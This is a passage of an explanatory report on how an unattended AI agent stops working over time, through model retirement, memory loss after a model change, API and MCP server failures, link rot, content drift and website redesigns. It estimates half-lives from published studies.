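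OpenAI's reusable prompts raise a similar problem. They let a developer save a prompt with OpenAI and refer to it by an identifier. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close this service on 30 November and told developers to copy their saved prompts into their own code. The planning agent's instructions are in its scaffold, so neither closure would affect it.

### What happens to an agent's memory

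If the redirected requests succeed, the agent keeps working with a model that didn't write its memory. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of this in AgingBench, the set of simulated histories described earlier. They ran each history twice. In both runs, one model maintained the memory for the first 30 sessions. A second model then took over maintaining it in one run, while the first model continued in the other. The model that read the memory and answered questions stayed the same throughout.

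The histories contained facts that never changed, such as the number of a library card, all of them stated in the first eight sessions. At session 50, Zhu and colleagues checked which facts were still in the memory, counting only those it had held at session 8:

loss from replacement = share kept without the replacement − share kept with it

Both runs include the forgetting that would have happened anyway, so the difference between them is the effect of the new model. The table shows this difference in percentage points, and a negative number means that the agent lost facts because of the replacement.

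| Memory design | GPT-4o mini to GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Luna to GPT-4o mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 to 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes that the model edits itself | +21 | −18 | +1 | 0 |
| Running summary | +3 | −24 | −22 | +5 |
| Repeatedly consolidated memory | −7 | +1 | −64 | +4 |
| Seven searchable designs | 0 to +1 | −1 to 0 | −2 to 0 | −3 to 0 |

The seven searchable designs, which keep the original history or separate items extracted from it, barely changed. No model writes to the simplest of these, so there was no model to replace. The other three designs put the whole memory into the prompt and have the model rewrite it as the history grows, so a new model may drop what the old one kept.

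The 64-point loss mentioned earlier came from an upgrade. When each model maintained a consolidated memory alone, Claude Haiku 4.5 had lost 30% of the facts by session 50, and the newer Haiku 5.5 had lost 88%. When Haiku 5.5 took over the older model's memory at session 30, the share of facts retained fell towards Haiku 5.5's own level. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the effect of an upgrade depends on how the new model handles that particular memory, and that a stronger model can lose more.

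The average 24-point loss for running summaries has a standard deviation of 50 points across 18 histories, so the replacement probably helped in some of them. The Haiku 4.5 figures come from only 12 histories. The histories are also synthetic, and a real redirect would usually change the model that reads the memory as well as the one that writes it.

Replacing the model that reads an agent's memory can greatly improve its answers. Zhu and colleagues tested models in separate runs, each using one model throughout. When the prompt contained the entire history, GPT-4o mini answered 8% of factual questions correctly at session 50, while GPT-6 Luna, which OpenAI recommends as its replacement, answered 94%. With the simplest searchable memory, the scores were 58% and 62%, because the many similar entries hampered both models. No model rewrites the planning agent's list of reported notices, so a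 change of model should leave it intact.

### The same prompt with a different model

Other evidence on how agents behave after a change of model is thinner. Basu Mallick and colleagues reported that their September 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash used 24% fewer tokens in its answers than the stable version, and that the smaller Flash-Lite used 50% fewer. They also reported that the score on a test of programming tasks rose from 48.9% to 54%. An agent moved to such a model might do its job better and at lower cost, but send shorter messages.

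In the forum post *Gemini-flash-latest on Vertex AI*, a developer compared three models in a vehicle-search agent, using the same instructions for each. The agent called its tools correctly with all three. Its answers were 362 tokens long with the alias `gemini-flash-latest`, 292 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 283 with Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The developer found the Gemini 3 Flash Preview answers less natural and less polished.

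The same developer couldn't find out which model was behind the alias, because Google Cloud's responses only repeated the alias. On seven test prompts, the alias gave the same answer as Gemini 2.5 Flash five times and the same answer as Gemini 3 Flash Preview four times. The developer concluded that the alias led to a third model. This is possible, but a hosted model's answers can vary even at temperature zero, and seven prompts are too few to settle it. If an attentive developer can't identify the model, the neighbours reading the planning agent's messages have little chance of noticing a change.

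Even a pinned version can change slightly. Anthropic keeps a model's weights fixed but sometimes updates the software around it, including the safety filters and the code that selects each word, and says this can slightly alter the model's behaviour.

### What to expect at retirement

The table applies if the endpoint remains open and, where the agent moves to a new model, that model accepts the old requests. If the new model rejects them, the log will usually show error 400 from the day of the move.

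| What the agent uses | Likely outcome at retirement | Visible sign |
|---|---|---|
| Exact name at Anthropic or OpenAI, dated or undated | Requests fail | Errors in the log, 404 at Anthropic |
| Exact name at Google | Requests fail or go to a newer model | Error 404, or a notice in Google's change log |
| Alias that crosses generations, such as `gemini-flash-latest` | The agent has usually moved already | An email to the customer, and perhaps a change in style or cost |
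| Azure deployment without upgrades | Requests fail | Error 410 |
| Azure deployment that upgrades at a new default | The agent has usually moved already | A new version on the deployment's details page |
| Azure deployment that upgrades at expiry | The agent moves when the old version retires | A new version on the deployment's details page |
| Fallback list at a routing service | The next working model answers, if retirement triggers the list | Another model's name in the usage record |
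| Anthropic's fallback feature | Requests fail | Error 404 |

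## How fast the web services an agent calls change or disappear

An agent can do very little if its tools have stopped working, even if its model is still available. The planning agent needs a chat service to accept its message each morning, and other agents search the web, update databases or file bug reports through similar services. Model providers change their APIs too, but an agent usually depends on only one or two of those, while it may use dozens of tools run by companies and hobbyists its author has never dealt with.

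### How a call breaks

To post its message, the scaffold sends a request to an address at the chat service. The request has headers, lines of information that come before the content and include the access token, and fields for the chat group and the text. The service replies with a status code and some data. The company that runs the service can break this call by:

- removing the address or moving the function elsewhere
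- renaming a field
- requiring a parameter that the old request doesn't contain
- introducing a charge or a new access rule
- closing the whole service

One API update may require several corrections to the code that calls it. SwitchBot changed its API for controlling locks and lights in 2022. *Database-Augmented RAG for Automated Repair of REST API Misuses* (2026) describes how developers moving from version 1.0 to 1.1 had to change both the request address and the headers.

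Most of these changes produce an error in the log, but a changed default is harder to notice. In *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested two versions of GitHub's MCP server, which lets agents manage code repositories. When an agent creates a repository by sending only a name, version 1.3 makes the repository public and version 1.4 makes it private. If an abandoned agent published each weekly report in a new repository this way, the upgrade would hide every later report from its readers, while the agent's log would show only successes.

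The model probably wouldn't flag a plausible wrong value either. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment by Kraishan, who inserted faults into tools and found that agents flagged such values far less often than explicit errors.

### Fixed calls and fresh descriptions

The planning agent's author wrote the chat request into the scaffold, which will send the same fields until someone edits the code. An agent that uses an MCP server can adapt more easily. It first requests a list of tools from the server, which returns each tool's name, a plain-language description and a schema that formally lists the parameters the tool accepts. The model uses this information to write the call, so if the server's developer renames a field, the model gets the new name the next time the agent requests the list.

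A model can handle small changes in how a tool is presented. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy, 2026) tested a small open-weight model, Qwen3.5-9B, on 300 tasks, each with one suitable tool. It then changed how the tools were presented to the model, but not what they did. Changes to the parameters, such as new names, lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points, and changes to the descriptions, such as outdated examples, lowered it by 1.3. Both differences are close to the variation between runs on the unaltered tools. Adding one similar tool to the list lowered accuracy by 4.7 points, because the model sometimes chose the wrong one.

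Those changes were simulated, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues compared them with 11 real ones announced by Stripe, a payments company, and Notion, which makes software for shared notes. Six were the same kinds of changes to parameters and descriptions as in the simulation, and three resembled the added tool. The other two were larger restructurings that the experiment didn't cover.

Calls fixed in code and calls written from fresh descriptions therefore have different weaknesses:

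| Change to the service | Call fixed in the code | Call written from a current description |
|---|---|---|
| Field renamed | Usually fails | Usually works |
| New required parameter | Fails | Works if the model can find the value |
| Default changed | Works, with a different result | The same, unless the description mentions the default |
| Similar tool added | No effect | The model may choose the wrong tool |
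| New charge or access rule | Fails | Fails |
| Service closed | Fails | Fails |

Some agents also keep notes on which calls worked before. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) points out that these notes become invalid when an API changes and that agents rarely check them against the current version. Such an agent may read the API's new description and still copy an old call from its notes.

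Getting the latest description of a tool doesn't help if the developer changes the tool's behaviour without updating the description. Kim and Kang found this in DBHub, an MCP server for databases. Version 0.22.2 let a certain call alter the database even in read-only mode, while version 0.22.6 rejects the same call, but the relevant description is identical in both.

### How agents perform on changed tools

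Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *MCPEvol-Bench*, tested agents on longer jobs. They took 123 working MCP servers with 1,272 tools and used a language model to write 201 tasks, such as finding morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and adding them to a travel plan. An average task needed more than four tool calls and offered the agent about 26 tools. Claude Opus 4.5 then revised the servers' code as a developer might, for up to five rounds, with instructions to keep existing functions working. Twelve models attempted the tasks before and after the revisions, and another model scored their results from 1 to 10. Six of the twelve show the range:

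| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 4.43 | −15.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.38 | 3.41 | +0.9% |

The weakest models' performance hardly changed, probably because they were already failing many of the tasks. All twelve models are now well behind the best ones, but an abandoned agent is likely to be using an old model.

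Adding a tool did the most harm, lowering the score by 0.96 points on average. Adding a tool and rewriting the descriptions of related ones lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description alone lowered it by 0.81. Removing a tool lowered it by only 0.13, and replacing a tool or cutting unnecessary parameters raised it slightly. These figures are rough, because when a server had undergone several kinds of change, Liu and colleagues divided the effect equally among them. Removal also looks safer here than it would be in practice, because the revising model moved a tool's essential functions into another one before removing it, whereas a real developer might simply delete the tool.

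Rewritten descriptions may have had a larger effect here than in Chattopadhyay's experiment because the tasks were longer. For GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models, errors in planning and in interpreting results each rose by about 35%, while malformed calls and unsuitable choices of tool didn't increase significantly. In the train task, the agent originally asked for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. After a revised description suggested looking up station codes first, the agent did that, but then searched only one station in each city and returned an incomplete list. Its score fell to 5. This was silent degradation, because the shorter list would have looked normal to the traveller.

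Liu and colleagues also tested models on 86 tasks using 50 old versions of real servers. GPT-5.4 scored 12.3% lower on the old versions than on the current ones, Sonnet 4.6 11.7% lower and Opus 4.6 4.1% lower. These results support the idea that agents do worse when a task and a server version don't match. They don't show that servers become harder to use as they age, because the comparison goes from current versions back to old ones.

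### How quickly tool servers stop working

The same paper has the best available figures on how fast tools disappear. Liu and colleagues found 1,869 remote MCP servers, which run on someone else's computers, through Smithery, a site that lists and hosts them. They tested each server weekly for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% in week 1 to 52.0% in week 12. The most common errors were "Bad Request" (18.9%) and "Internal Server Error" (16.7%), which Liu and colleagues attribute to incompatible updates. Some servers that returned "Bad Request" may still have worked for programs that sent requests in a different form.

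An agent's author would have noticed a server that was already broken, so the useful figure is the share of initially working servers that were left, 52.0/72.7, or about 71.5%. There are 11 weekly intervals between week 1 and week 12. If the failure rate was constant,

r = −ln(52.0 / 72.7) / 11 ≈ 0.030 per week

half-life = 0.693 / r ≈ 23 weeks

or a little over five months. This treats the fall in the total as if no server had recovered. If some did, others must have failed to replace them, and an individual server's first failure would come sooner than the calculation suggests.

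An agent that needs several servers fares worse. If it needs five, and they fail independently at this rate, the chance that all five still work after 11 weeks is

(52.0 / 72.7)⁵ ≈ 0.19

After six months it's about 2%. The whole set has a half-life of about four and a half weeks, a fifth of the half-life of one server.

The five servers probably do not fail independently. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 65 of 76 reachable servers were on the network of one company, Cloudflare, so a failure there could stop all five tools at once. Shared causes like this make failures cluster, so for the same individual failure rate, more agents keep all their tools. If the five servers always failed together, the chance that all of them work after 11 weeks would be the same as for one server, 71.5%. The true figure for an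 agent with five typical Smithery servers probably lies between 19% and 71.5%.

An agent's tools also probably wouldn't be typical Smithery servers. Anthropic introduced the protocol only in November 2024, and many servers are experiments. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, checked six online directories of MCP projects and rejected about half the entries as placeholders, inactive copies, abandoned prototypes and the like. Someone choosing a tool for daily work would more likely pick one from an established company. The failure rate should also fall over time, because the least reliable servers fail first.

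An agent can avoid remote servers by running the server program on its own machine. Liu and colleagues studied 515 packages of such programs, with 9,273 past versions. Between the first and latest versions, developers had changed 54.6% of the original tools (32.5% modified and 22.1% deprecated). The version histories differ in length, so these percentages can't give a yearly rate. An agent pinned to one version keeps the old tools until something they depend on breaks. That may not take long, since Liu and colleagues couldn't deploy most of the 1,461 packages they downloaded.

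### Other counts of MCP servers

Two other measurements look much worse, but neither gives the lifetime of a tool that an agent would use.

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched the public internet for MCP servers and confirmed 464 on 21 July 2026. Three days later, 193 (41.6%) were unreachable. Liu and colleagues' results rule out a constant failure rate this high for servers in general, since it would mean a half-life of less than four days and leave only about one server in a million running after 11 weeks. Padilla's search picked up many servers that nobody had meant to keep running: previews of unfinished projects, automated tests that start a server and then delete it, and programs on developers' laptops. Some of the 193 probably became reachable again when a laptop came back online. Only 9 of the 41 servers that Padilla considered the most dangerous had gone, and he suggests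 that the dangerous ones last because people use them for real work.

Sohail tried 179 server addresses from two directories in June 2025, and 76 (42.5%) accepted a connection. The share was 69.0% in the official MCP directory and 37.3% on Smithery, where he had deliberately included little-used servers. A single snapshot can't distinguish a server that failed last week from one that never worked. The result measures the quality of the directories rather than how long an agent's tools keep working, because someone setting up an agent would have seen an error at a dead address and chosen another tool.

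### Established web APIs

Large companies' APIs last longer than hobbyists' MCP servers, though they often change with little warning. Yasmin, Tian and Yang (2020), in *A First Look at the Deprecation of RESTful APIs*, compared successive versions of 212 web APIs. They found 251 versions with breaking changes, most of them from Microsoft's Azure and Google. For 87.3% of them, the previous version's specification hadn't marked anything as deprecated.

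Even a company that announces a change rarely notifies the program making the calls. Among 219 APIs with deprecated features, Yasmin and colleagues found only three that put a warning in the response. The others relied on channels that an abandoned agent's scaffold doesn't read: documentation, release notes, blogs, forums and perhaps emails, which the researchers couldn't check.

Most updates are harmless, however. Robles, Potes and colleagues, in *Exploratory Analysis of the Structural Evolution of public REST APIs*, examined 784 steps from one version to the next in 225 Azure APIs and found a breaking change in 13% of them. The commonest was an additional parameter. Robles and colleagues counted renamed parameters as harmless, which they may not be for a call fixed in code, so the true share could be higher. If every step carried the same 13% risk and the agent had to accept every new version,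 it would have an even chance of surviving five updates:

0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50

The risk varies between APIs, though, and about two thirds of the 225 had no breaking changes. Serbout and Pautasso (2024), in *How Many Web APIs Evolve Following Semantic Versioning?*, studied a broader collection from GitHub of 3,075 APIs that had released at least one new version. Of these, 927 had never introduced a clearly breaking change, while 1,211 had at some point removed an address without first deprecating it. Version numbers were a poor guide to which updates would break things. By convention, a change in only the last number, as from 2.1.3 to 2.1.4, means a small compatible repair, but 557 such updates removed an address.

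These studies count versions, so they don't show how many years an unchanged call will keep working. As Serbout and Pautasso (2023) note, an incompatible version harms existing users only if the provider stops running the old one. Some providers run old versions for years. Stripe fixes each account to the version that was current when the account first made a request, and in 2017 it said that every version since 2011 still worked. Six years of breaking changes would therefore not have affected a program written for Stripe in 2011 and then abandoned.

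The planning agent makes one fixed call to one chat service. If a large company runs that service and keeps its old versions, the call could keep working through several generations of models. If the agent posts through a hobbyist's MCP server, the half-life of five months is a better guide to how long the call will last.

### The closure of the Bing Search APIs

Even a service that has stayed compatible for years can break an agent if the company closes it. Microsoft's Bing Search APIs gave developers' programs web and image results. On 12 May 2025, Microsoft announced that it would shut the APIs down on 11 August, 91 days later. According to PPC Land's *Microsoft ends Bing Search APIs on August 11* (2025), the closure covered every price tier, and Microsoft said it would shut down existing customers' instances as well as refuse new customers.

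Dubois reported on the day of the closure that Microsoft had made an exception for its largest customers, such as the search engine DuckDuckGo (*Microsoft Retires Bing Search APIs Today*). Microsoft offered everyone else a search feature inside its Azure service for building AI agents (Thurrott, *Microsoft is Retiring Bing Search APIs*, 2025). That feature returns Bing's data as part of a chatbot's answer, while the old API returned a list of results. Someone with an old agent would therefore have had to open an account with a different product and rewrite the code that read the results.

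An agent that called Bing directly and had no other search tool lost web search that day, whether its author had hard-coded the call or the model wrote it anew each time. An agent that searched through an MCP server had a better chance of keeping it, because the person running the server, who had probably never heard of the agent, could switch to another search engine without changing the tool's name or parameters.

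## How fast web pages disappear or change their content

The planning agent can become useless even if every service it calls still works, because the council can delete or move its page of notices, or put something else at the same address. Link rot means that a web address no longer leads to a page, while content drift means that the address still works but shows different content.

### What the agent receives

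When the scaffold requests a page, status code 200 means that the request succeeded. Once the original page has gone or changed, the agent may receive:

- **An error.** The server returns 404, or there is no reply at all because the site's domain no longer exists.
- **A redirect to the home page.** The site sends the scaffold to its front page, which arrives with code 200.
- **A working page that says something else.** The address is the same and the code is 200, but the text is different.

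A programmer can check for page-loading errors with one line of code, and can detect a redirect by comparing the final address with the requested one. A page whose content has changed may give no such sign, and *Perma* (2014), a study of links in legal writing, describes this as the hardest kind of link problem to detect. Someone who knew the old page might notice, but the model has only the current text unless the scaffold kept an earlier copy. For example, a 2008 New York Times article linked to a city council member's official page, and the same address later led to the page of whoever held the seat. An agent set up to follow the first member's announcements could have started reporting his successor's instead.

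Some servers return code 200, which means success, even when a page doesn't exist. Programmers call this a soft 404. In *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, Zhang (2026) requested random, non-existent addresses on about 1,500 sites, and 13.1% of the sites that answered returned 200. Some sent a home page or a list of articles that looked like an ordinary page. *SemLink* (2026) uses the term "soft link rot" for soft 404s, generic home pages and parked domains, which show only a placeholder.

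Zhang's best combination of simple checks flagged a page if it came from a redirect to the home page, resembled what the site returns for a made-up address, or had fewer than 930 characters of text. It caught 86% of unusable responses, including pages that blocked the visitor, and wrongly flagged about 6% of usable ones. But it can't detect a full-length page on the wrong subject, and the agent's author would have had to add the checks before leaving.

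### The Pew study

*When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024), a study by the American research organisation Pew Research Center, measured link rot in a random sample of almost a million pages from Common Crawl, a nonprofit archive of the web. The sample had about 91,000 pages for each year from 2013 to 2023, all of which existed when Common Crawl collected them. The researchers tried to open each page again in October and early November 2023.

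"When Online Content Disappears", a 2024 Pew Research Center study, found that 25% of a sample of web pages collected by Common Crawl from 2013 to 2023 had gone by October 2023, including 38% of those from 2013. Even among the 2023 pages, collected only about six months before, 8% were missing. The 25% is made up of 16% that had disappeared from sites that still worked and 9% whose entire domain had gone. Since most of the missing pages were on sites that still worked, their information may have moved rather than been lost.

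Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as lost only if its domain had disappeared from the internet's address system or the server returned one of nine error codes. They counted soft 404s and changed pages as accessible, so the study probably understates how many pages had become useless. However, a few of the nine codes can indicate a temporary fault, so some pages counted as lost may have come back.

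The researchers also tested links on American government websites and found that 6% were dead. City governments' pages were the most likely to contain a broken link, so an agent that reads a town council's website may be especially likely to encounter one.

In April 2026 the Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* reported how many of Pew's missing pages survive in the Wayback Machine, the Archive's public collection of old web pages. The analysis covered 5.4 million addresses, including the links that Pew had tested on news, government and Wikipedia pages. About 26% of the addresses were dead, 16% with copies in the Wayback Machine and about 10% without. Of the general pages from 2013, 38% were missing, including about 15% that the Wayback Machine had saved. It had almost all the missing pages from the last three years, but only because the Archive had imported recent data from Common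 Crawl, the source of Pew's sample.

These archived copies are useful to a person following an old footnote, but they wouldn't help the planning agent, which needs this week's notices. An agent that reads something fixed, such as a table of conversion factors, could use an archived copy if its author had programmed it to look for one.

### From page loss to a half-life

If pages fail at a constant rate, the 2013 figure is enough to calculate it. After ten years, 62% of the pages were left:

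r = −ln(0.62) / 10 ≈ 0.048 per year

half-life = 0.693 / r ≈ 14.5 years

At that rate, only about 2% of the 2023 pages would have disappeared after six months, but 8% had. The next table makes the same comparison for other years, and its last column gives the half-life implied by each year's loss alone.

| Year of sample | Approximate time until the check | Pages lost | Loss predicted by a 14.5-year half-life | Half-life implied by this year alone |
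|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 8% | 2% | 4 years |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 7% | 6 years |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 11% | 7 years |
| 2019 | 4.5 years | 32% | 19% | 8 years |
| 2017 | 6.5 years | 26% | 27% | 15 years |
| 2013 | 10 years | 38% | 38% | 14.5 years |

The pages in a collection disappear more slowly as it ages, probably because the short-lived ones go first. Job adverts and event listings disappear within months, while a university's home page can last for decades. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* (2009) reports the same pattern in an early study by Koehler, whose random collection lost about 67% of its pages over four years and then reached a "steady state".

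Age can't explain all the differences between samples, since the 2017 sample lost fewer pages than the 2019 one. Temporary faults may also exaggerate the loss among the newest pages, where a few extra errors make a large difference. Still, 14.5 years is too optimistic for the first few years after someone abandons an agent. The 2021 sample suggests a failure rate of about 0.1 per year over two and a half years, the same as the hypothetical rate used earlier for the council's page. A page that had already been at its address for ten years would probably last longer.

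### Why other studies find faster or slower loss

Links in the New York Times disappeared at about the same rate as Pew's pages. *What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, by Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain in CJR, examines the nearly 2.3 million links to other sites in the newspaper's articles from 1996 to mid-2019. Of the links that led to a specific page instead of a home page, 25% were dead. The share was 6% for links from 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998. If the 2008 links were 11 or 12 years old when checked, their half-life was between 13 and 15 years.

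Legal citations appear to fail much more often, mainly because *Perma* counted a link as failed if it no longer led to the cited material. About half of the 555 links in US Supreme Court opinions had failed by this definition, as had 66% to 73% of the links in three Harvard law journals. Only 36% of the Supreme Court links had failed by status code alone. Research assistants opened the 353 pages that returned code 200 and found that 76 lacked the cited material. Of these, 32 were redirects, 29 were soft 404s and only 5 were pages with updated content. Most of the failures that the status codes missed were therefore of kinds that a careful scaffold could detect.

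*The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine* gives a half-life of 10 years for web addresses in scholarly citations, based on 4,387 addresses in articles from 1995 to 2004. Pages below the top level of a site disappeared much more often than home pages.

*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), by Old Dominion University's Web Science and Digital Libraries group, studied 27.3 million addresses that the Wayback Machine first archived between 1996 and 2021. Only 35.3% still worked in 2023. The group reports a median lifespan of 2.3 years overall, 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for deeper pages, but it calculated these figures only from pages that had already died. Leaving out surviving pages makes lifespans look too short, especially for recent pages. For example, a page first archived in 2020 could count only if it had died within about three years.

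The surviving share is a better guide. About 40% of the addresses first archived between 2012 and 2021 still worked in 2023, with similar figures for home pages and deeper pages. If their average age was six or seven years, the half-life was roughly five years. That is much shorter than Pew's figure, partly because the group counted more kinds of error as dead links, including refused requests and timeouts.

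The most alarming figure comes from Ahrefs, a company that sells tools for improving a site's position in search results, but it measures the loss of links rather than the loss of the pages they point to. Stox, in *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years*, examined links pointing to about two million websites and counted two thirds of those links as dead. In about a third of the losses, the page containing the link was still online and its owner had removed the link. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how long an address in an agent's settings file will work.

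In a newer study, *RefinedGAW*, Idahl, Astappiev and colleagues (2026) tried on 3 August 2026 to download a sample of pages that a crawler had collected from German universities since 2012. They succeeded with 36% of the pages overall, ranging from 19% for pages from February 2013 to 75% for those from June 2025. Of all the pages, 25% were missing and 13% were on domains that no longer existed. A further 21%, a third of the failures, were not downloaded because of robots.txt, a file in which a site's owner lists what automated visitors shouldn't fetch. The failure rate therefore depends heavily on whether these pages are counted. The sample also counts each version of a page's text separately, so it gives extra weight to pages that change often.

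### How often content drifts

Estimates of content drift vary even more, because some researchers measure any substantial change in the text while others ask whether the page still serves its purpose. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) compared archived copies of pages cited in scientific articles with the live versions and found that the text had changed for more than 75% of the references. It also cites Jackson's analysis of the UK Web Archive, in which 60% of addresses were dead or unrecognisably different after two years. Similarly, Idahl and colleagues found that only about a quarter of the pages they could still download had nearly the same text as before.

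This kind of change is harmless or even necessary for many agents. The planning agent would have nothing to report if the council never changed its page, but it does depend on the page still carrying planning notices.

Bowers and colleagues asked a question closer to this one. Human reviewers looked at 4,500 of the New York Times links that still worked and judged whether each page contained the information the article had referred to. They found that 13% had drifted, including 4% of those from 2019 and 25% of those from 2009. Combining the 2009 figure with the 43% of links from 2008 that were dead gives a rough estimate of the share that remained useful after 11 or 12 years:

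0.57 × 0.75 ≈ 0.43

This is a half-life of nine or ten years, compared with 13 to 15 for dead links alone.

Zhang's recent figures are lower. In October 2026, he fetched 4,795 pages that AI systems had cited in a 2023 collection of expert-checked answers, and used a language model to compare each usable page with the passage saved in 2023. The live pages no longer supported 5.8% of the claims that the old passages had supported. When Zhang treated every response with code 200 as the real page, apparent drift rose to 21.9%, mostly because error pages, block notices and half-loaded pages counted as changed content. Judged by status code alone, 11.8% of the addresses were dead. Adding parked domains and soft 404s (error pages sent with a success code) raised this to 16.0%. Some of the addresses came from an older collection of web pages and may have failed before 2023.

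A page's content can also change because someone else has taken over its address. The Supreme Court cited a page at ssnat.com in 2011, and by the time of the *Perma* study the page contained only a message about how quickly online information vanishes. In Old Dominion's sample, 489 addresses redirected to the music video used for the "rickrolling" prank, and others led to an online pharmacy. Whoever buys a lapsed domain can decide what an abandoned agent reads there, including instructions aimed at the model.

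### Ten fixed addresses or a fresh search

An agent that reads several pages is likely to lose one of them soon. Suppose its settings file lists ten addresses on different sites, and that they disappear independently at the rates Pew found:

| Time since the agent was set up | Chance that one page still works | Chance that all ten work | Average number still working |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 92% | 43% | 9.2 |
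| 1.5 years | 85% | 20% | 8.5 |
| 2.5 years | 78% | 8% | 7.8 |
| 10 years | 62% | 1% | 6.2 |

The full set of ten pages has a half-life of less than six months. Assuming a constant rate of loss based on the 2013 pages would have given 17 months. Ten pages on one site would be more likely to survive or fail together, as would tool servers on a shared network.

The effect of losing pages depends on the agent's task. An agent that summarises ten news sites can lose four of them and still produce a summary. An agent that adds up housing figures from ten towns and skips pages that don't load will give a wrong total as soon as one page disappears.

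An agent that searches the web afresh each time has no list of addresses to go out of date, and it has a good chance of finding pages that have moved. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* cites a 2000 study in which Lawrence and colleagues found that between 23% and 53% of the web addresses in computer science papers no longer worked. By searching, partly by hand, they reduced the share they couldn't find to 3%. If the council moved its notices to a new address, a searching agent would probably find them the next morning.

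In exchange, the agent depends on a search service, which can close, as Bing's did, and the agent's sources keep changing. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) tracked for 90 days how often AI search engines cited different pages of a website. After two weeks, 47% of the variation between pages was still the same for Gemini, 40% for ChatGPT and 22% for Perplexity. After ten weeks, the figures were 29%, 14% and zero. A planning agent that relied on search might read the council's page one morning and a local newspaper's summary the next, or pick up notices for a street with the same name in another town.

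## Website redesigns and blocking of automated browsers

Some agents use an automated browser, an ordinary browser controlled by a program, to click buttons and fill in forms on websites. Such an agent can fail on a page that still exists at the same address if the site's operator has redesigned the page or started blocking automated browsers.

### How a program finds a button

Suppose the council puts its planning notices behind a search form, so the agent has to type in the name of the street and click a button. The page's code contains these lines:

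```
<form>
  <input name="street">
  <input type="submit" value="Search">
</form>
```

A locator is an instruction that picks out one element of a web page. *Leveraging Flexible Tree Matching to Repair Broken Locators in Web Automation Scripts* (2021) explains that different locators can identify the same button by its position in the form, its text or its type. Instead of using a locator, the scaffold can send the page to a model, which chooses what to click.

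The council then adds a postcode box below the street box and renames the button "Find notices".

| Method | Instruction | After the redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Position | `/form/input[2]` | Selects the postcode box |
| Label | `/form/input[@value="Search"]` | Finds nothing |
| Type | `/form/input[@type="submit"]` | Still finds the button |
| Model | "Click the button that starts the search" | Very probably finds the button |

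The label locator at least produces an error. The position locator makes the scaffold click on an empty box. The click does nothing, and the agent may conclude that there are no notices. The type locator still works after this redesign but would fail if the developers rebuilt the button as a link.

Small changes like this are common on real sites. *Similarity-based web element localization for robust test automation* (2022) gives the example of YouTube's menu, where "History" moved from third place to fifth. A person would hardly notice, but a script that clicked on the third item would open something else.

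### How often fixed locators break

Most of the evidence on redesigns comes from software testing, where developers write scripts that click through their own site after each change. *ReproBreak* (Santos de Moura, Adamietz and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2016 study of 453 versions of web applications, in which locators, the parts of a script that identify elements on a page, caused 73.6% of 1,065 test breakages.

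One study found 9,572 locator edits in the test scripts of 211 open-source projects. To learn how many of these edits were necessary, the researchers took 580 from four projects, restored the old locator and reran the test. The test failed in 449 cases (77%), so most of the 580 edits were needed to keep the scripts working. These four projects had unusually many locator edits, and the counts don't measure how long a typical locator lasts.

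Scripts that extract information from other people's sites have the same problem. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (2026) describes a test with 320 questions, each answered by a small program that reads a live website. About 5% of the programs needed repair during the evaluation because the sites had changed.

### Web tasks that expired

Collections of test tasks for web agents give a better idea of the timescale. Mind2Web, released in 2023, contains recordings of people doing everyday tasks on real websites. About a year later, Pan, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *WebCanvas*, rechecked 780 of these tasks to build an updated collection, Mind2Web-Live. They found that 96 (12%) had expired completely because the sites had changed their content or how they worked. If tasks continued to expire at this rate,

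r = −ln(684 / 780) ≈ 0.13 per year

half-life = 0.693 / r ≈ 5.3 years

Pan and colleagues left out tasks that mentioned specific dates, but they still had to repair 18 of the 542 tasks in the new collection within three months. At that rate, about 13% would need repair in a year.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025), which introduced another updated collection, Online-Mind2Web, found a much greater loss. Of 650 randomly chosen Mind2Web tasks, 47% were invalid or had an outdated recorded route about two years after the original release. At a constant rate of loss, that is a half-life of 2.2 years.

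The two figures differ partly because the 47% includes tasks that were still possible by another route. A script that repeated the recorded clicks would fail on these tasks, while an agent that chose its own clicks might succeed. The half-life of about two years is therefore the better guide for a fixed script, and the half-life of about five years is the better guide for a model-guided agent.

People can also disagree about which tasks have expired. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticises the developers of one browser agent for excluding 55 tasks from another collection as "impossible" when many were merely difficult.

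### Model-driven agents on redesigned sites

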